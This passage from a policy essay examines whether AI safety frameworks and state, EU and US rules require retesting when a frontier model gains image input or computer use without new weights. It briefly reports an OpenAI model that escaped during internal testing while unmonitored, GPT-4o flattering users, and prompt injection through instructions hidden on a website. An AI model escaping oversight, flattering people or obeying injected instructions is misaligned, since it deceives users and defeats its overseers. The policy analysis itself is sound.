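OpenAI also decides every six months whether its most capable models need updated reports. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. The last exception lets a company rely on its full assessment of an earlier model. To qualify, the newer model must broadly introduce no new kinds of risk, score no higher on quick tests of dangerous capabilities, and have no known differences likely to increase the risk.

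A finished model that differs from its preview only in formatting might qualify, but one that can now operate a computer would be less likely to, because the ability to act could well increase the risk.

### California, New York, Illinois and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Deploying a model means making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving others access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

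This exception would cover a laboratory that receives a model to test it for weapons risks. It would be hard to apply to a preview that customers use for their daily work, even if the company also hopes to learn from them. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 therefore looks like a deployment under this definition.

The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to explain in a published framework how they decide whether a model has been "substantially modified", a term the law does not define. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, but the framework lists reasons for updating a report only for models subject to the EU AI Act. The nearest general provision is that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests to check whether a report needs updating, for instance when it releases an updated model. A reader in California can't tell from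 the framework whether adding computer use would be a substantial modification.

Lawmakers wanted a fairly light law. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes amendments that narrowed definitions, simplified the disclosures, and required a less demanding report from developers below the $500 million threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says companies can meet the transparency duties with their existing system cards. The basic report must list the types of output a model produces but not the types of input it accepts, so adding image input wouldn't make an earlier list inaccurate.

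New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws resemble California's, so they may leave companies with much the same discretion over what counts as a significant change. SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own rule for new features, though possibly many months after customers began using them.

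The federal arrangement is officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so the public can't check whether a feature added later counts as a new release. The government asked for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials saw a difference between limited and general access.

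### A text-only preview that gains image input and computer use

Suppose a company releases a text-only preview of a model powerful enough to fall under all these rules. Three months later, the company adds image input and computer use without changing the weights. The table shows what each rule would probably require. Each company policy applies only to the company that wrote it.

| Rule | When the preview comes out | When the features arrive |
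| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Tests; published results if it is a "major deployment" | New tests if the old reports no longer reasonably apply; publication again only for a "major deployment" |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analyzed; otherwise the next Risk Report | Nothing at once; the model appears in the next Risk Report |
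| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Assessment, unless a low-risk exception applies | Probably nothing, unless Google treats the result as a new version |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk assessment, documentation and a Model Report | Updated documentation; a new assessment and report first if the change materially undermines the old ones |
| California's SB 53 | Published transparency report | A new report only if the model is "substantially modified" |
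| New York's and Illinois's laws, from 2027 | Probably much as in California | Probably much as in California |
| US voluntary framework | Possible government access before release | Unclear |

None of these rules clearly requires the company to publish new safety results on the day the features arrive. The case for requiring new tests is strongest when the company adds computer use in Europe, because that feature changes what the model can do to other people's systems. Image input alone is less likely to require new tests. It might help someone troubleshoot a laboratory experiment from a photograph, but most of the extra harmful requests it makes possible would have nothing to do with mass casualties.

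The shoe shop mainly needs to know whether the assistant will refuse abusive requests that include pictures, accept a normal photograph of a damaged shoe, and ignore instructions hidden on a supplier's website. The AI company could meet all of its duties on catastrophic risk without answering any of these questions. If the shop operates in Europe, it can at least expect updated documentation that lists image input, but this would only show that the feature exists.

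The answers change if the company also trains the model further during those three months. Google would have to compare the new weights with the old, OpenAI would have another of its own reasons to update its EU report, and California's term "substantially modified" would fit more naturally. These rules therefore tend to apply more readily to new weights than to new features, even though adding tools greatly reduced refusals in several of the experiments with fixed weights.

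The effects would differ if a company opened a partner preview to everyone without changing anything else. Google could no longer rely on its exception for a few trusted testers. Anthropic would clearly be deploying the model publicly, and OpenAI might have to treat the wider access as a significant change in deployment conditions. Under California law, the company would already have deployed the model when its partners began using it for work, so a larger audience would not obviously require another report.

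### Disputes and enforcement

In the best-known dispute over previews, critics accused Google of breaking its commitments by publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, which Google denied. The dispute concerned when Google had to publish its first report, not whether it had to retest the model after a change. No regulator appears to have publicly penalized a company for adding a feature to an existing frontier model without repeating safety tests.

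Part of the reason is that such a violation would be hard to prove. If OpenAI decides that its old report still "reasonably" applies to a model with a new tool, an outsider would have to show that the decision was unreasonable, usually without seeing the internal tests. Anthropic's trigger also depends on what Anthropic itself determines.

SB 53 gives company promises somewhat more force. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a company follows its framework. A large developer that doesn't follow its framework can also face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that wrote "we repeat these tests whenever we add computer use" and then didn't repeat them would be in a much weaker legal position than one that promised to act "as appropriate". Unfortunately, this also gives companies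 a reason to write vaguer promises.

### How broad should the duty to test again be?

The case for a broad duty starts with evidence that features can change a model's behavior a great deal, in ways that are hard to predict. If a company has to test only the changes it judges significant, it may skip a test that would have shown a change was significant. OpenAI's trouble with Hugging Face illustrates this risk, although it happened during internal testing. According to Constantin, monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. After that misjudgment, OpenAI adopted a broad rule that made new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing required.

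A broad duty would also help the firms that build on these models. The company that trained the model can test a new feature once. Otherwise, thousands of customers would have to run similar tests themselves, with less knowledge of how the feature works.

The main argument against requiring full tests before every change is that AI companies constantly adjust system prompts, retrain classifiers and fix bugs. If each change required a month of expert red teaming, companies would either stop improving their products or rush the tests. The delay could also make users less safe. When GPT-4o began flattering people in April 2025, OpenAI changed its system prompt within hours of noticing the problem. Requiring full tests first would have kept the flattering version in use for longer.

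Readers of safety reports also have limited time, and could easily miss the one important report among a hundred on harmless changes. OpenAI makes a related point in its Preparedness Framework, arguing that more frequent releases require tests it can run quickly and often.

Both sides are partly right, because "testing" can mean an automated run that takes an hour or a study that takes months. A rough calculation shows why the cost matters. Suppose that a small change has a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault that would cost people $2 million, and that a test would catch half of such faults:

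0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $10,000

An automated test costing $5,000 would be worth running, but $200,000 of red-teaming would not. If the change adds computer use and the chance of a serious fault is 25 percent, the expected benefit rises to $250,000, which is more than the red-teaming costs. These numbers are invented, and companies rarely know the real probabilities. But the example suggests that companies should run cheap tests after a wide range of changes, and decide whether to run expensive ones based on the type of feature.

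Some company policies already have this structure. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and can follow them with a "deep dive" that may include outside experts or laboratory studies. Google's quick comparison of versions serves a similar purpose. But quick tests may not measure the change that matters. A general benchmark may show that a model is no better at mathematics or coding without detecting that it now follows instructions hidden in a web page. When a model gets a new tool, the quick tests need to include that tool.

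Small changes can also add up. If a company investigates only when a single update raises the success rate of attacks by at least 5 percentage points, five updates that each add 2 points will raise it by 10 without triggering an investigation. Google's policy avoids this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the version just before it. Anthropic's regular reports also address the problem, and its 2024 policy did so more directly by calling for a new assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

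Companies can also reduce delays by testing features before they are ready for customers. A company could give testers a preview model with an early version of its browser tool, then check only the differences when the feature launches. This works well for measuring dangerous capabilities, but less well for testing refusals and resistance to prompt injection, which depend on the final instructions, filters and permission requests.

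A rule can also specify when old test results are good enough. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for AI companies, based mainly on the EU Code. An earlier version has separate headings for "reassessment for material changes" and "safely derived models". These belong together because a duty to retest is easier to accept if a company can show that a minor variant doesn't need it.

Anthropic has proposed a law requiring companies to publish system cards and update them "if models are substantially modified". It wants the standards to be flexible and light, and to apply only to the largest developers. That would keep costs down for small companies, but a large one could still argue that adding a browser without changing the weights does not modify the model. Lawmakers could close this gap by listing a few additions that always count as substantial modifications, such as a new type of input,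 the ability to run code, or control of a computer. Companies could still fix urgent problems immediately and test the fix afterwards.
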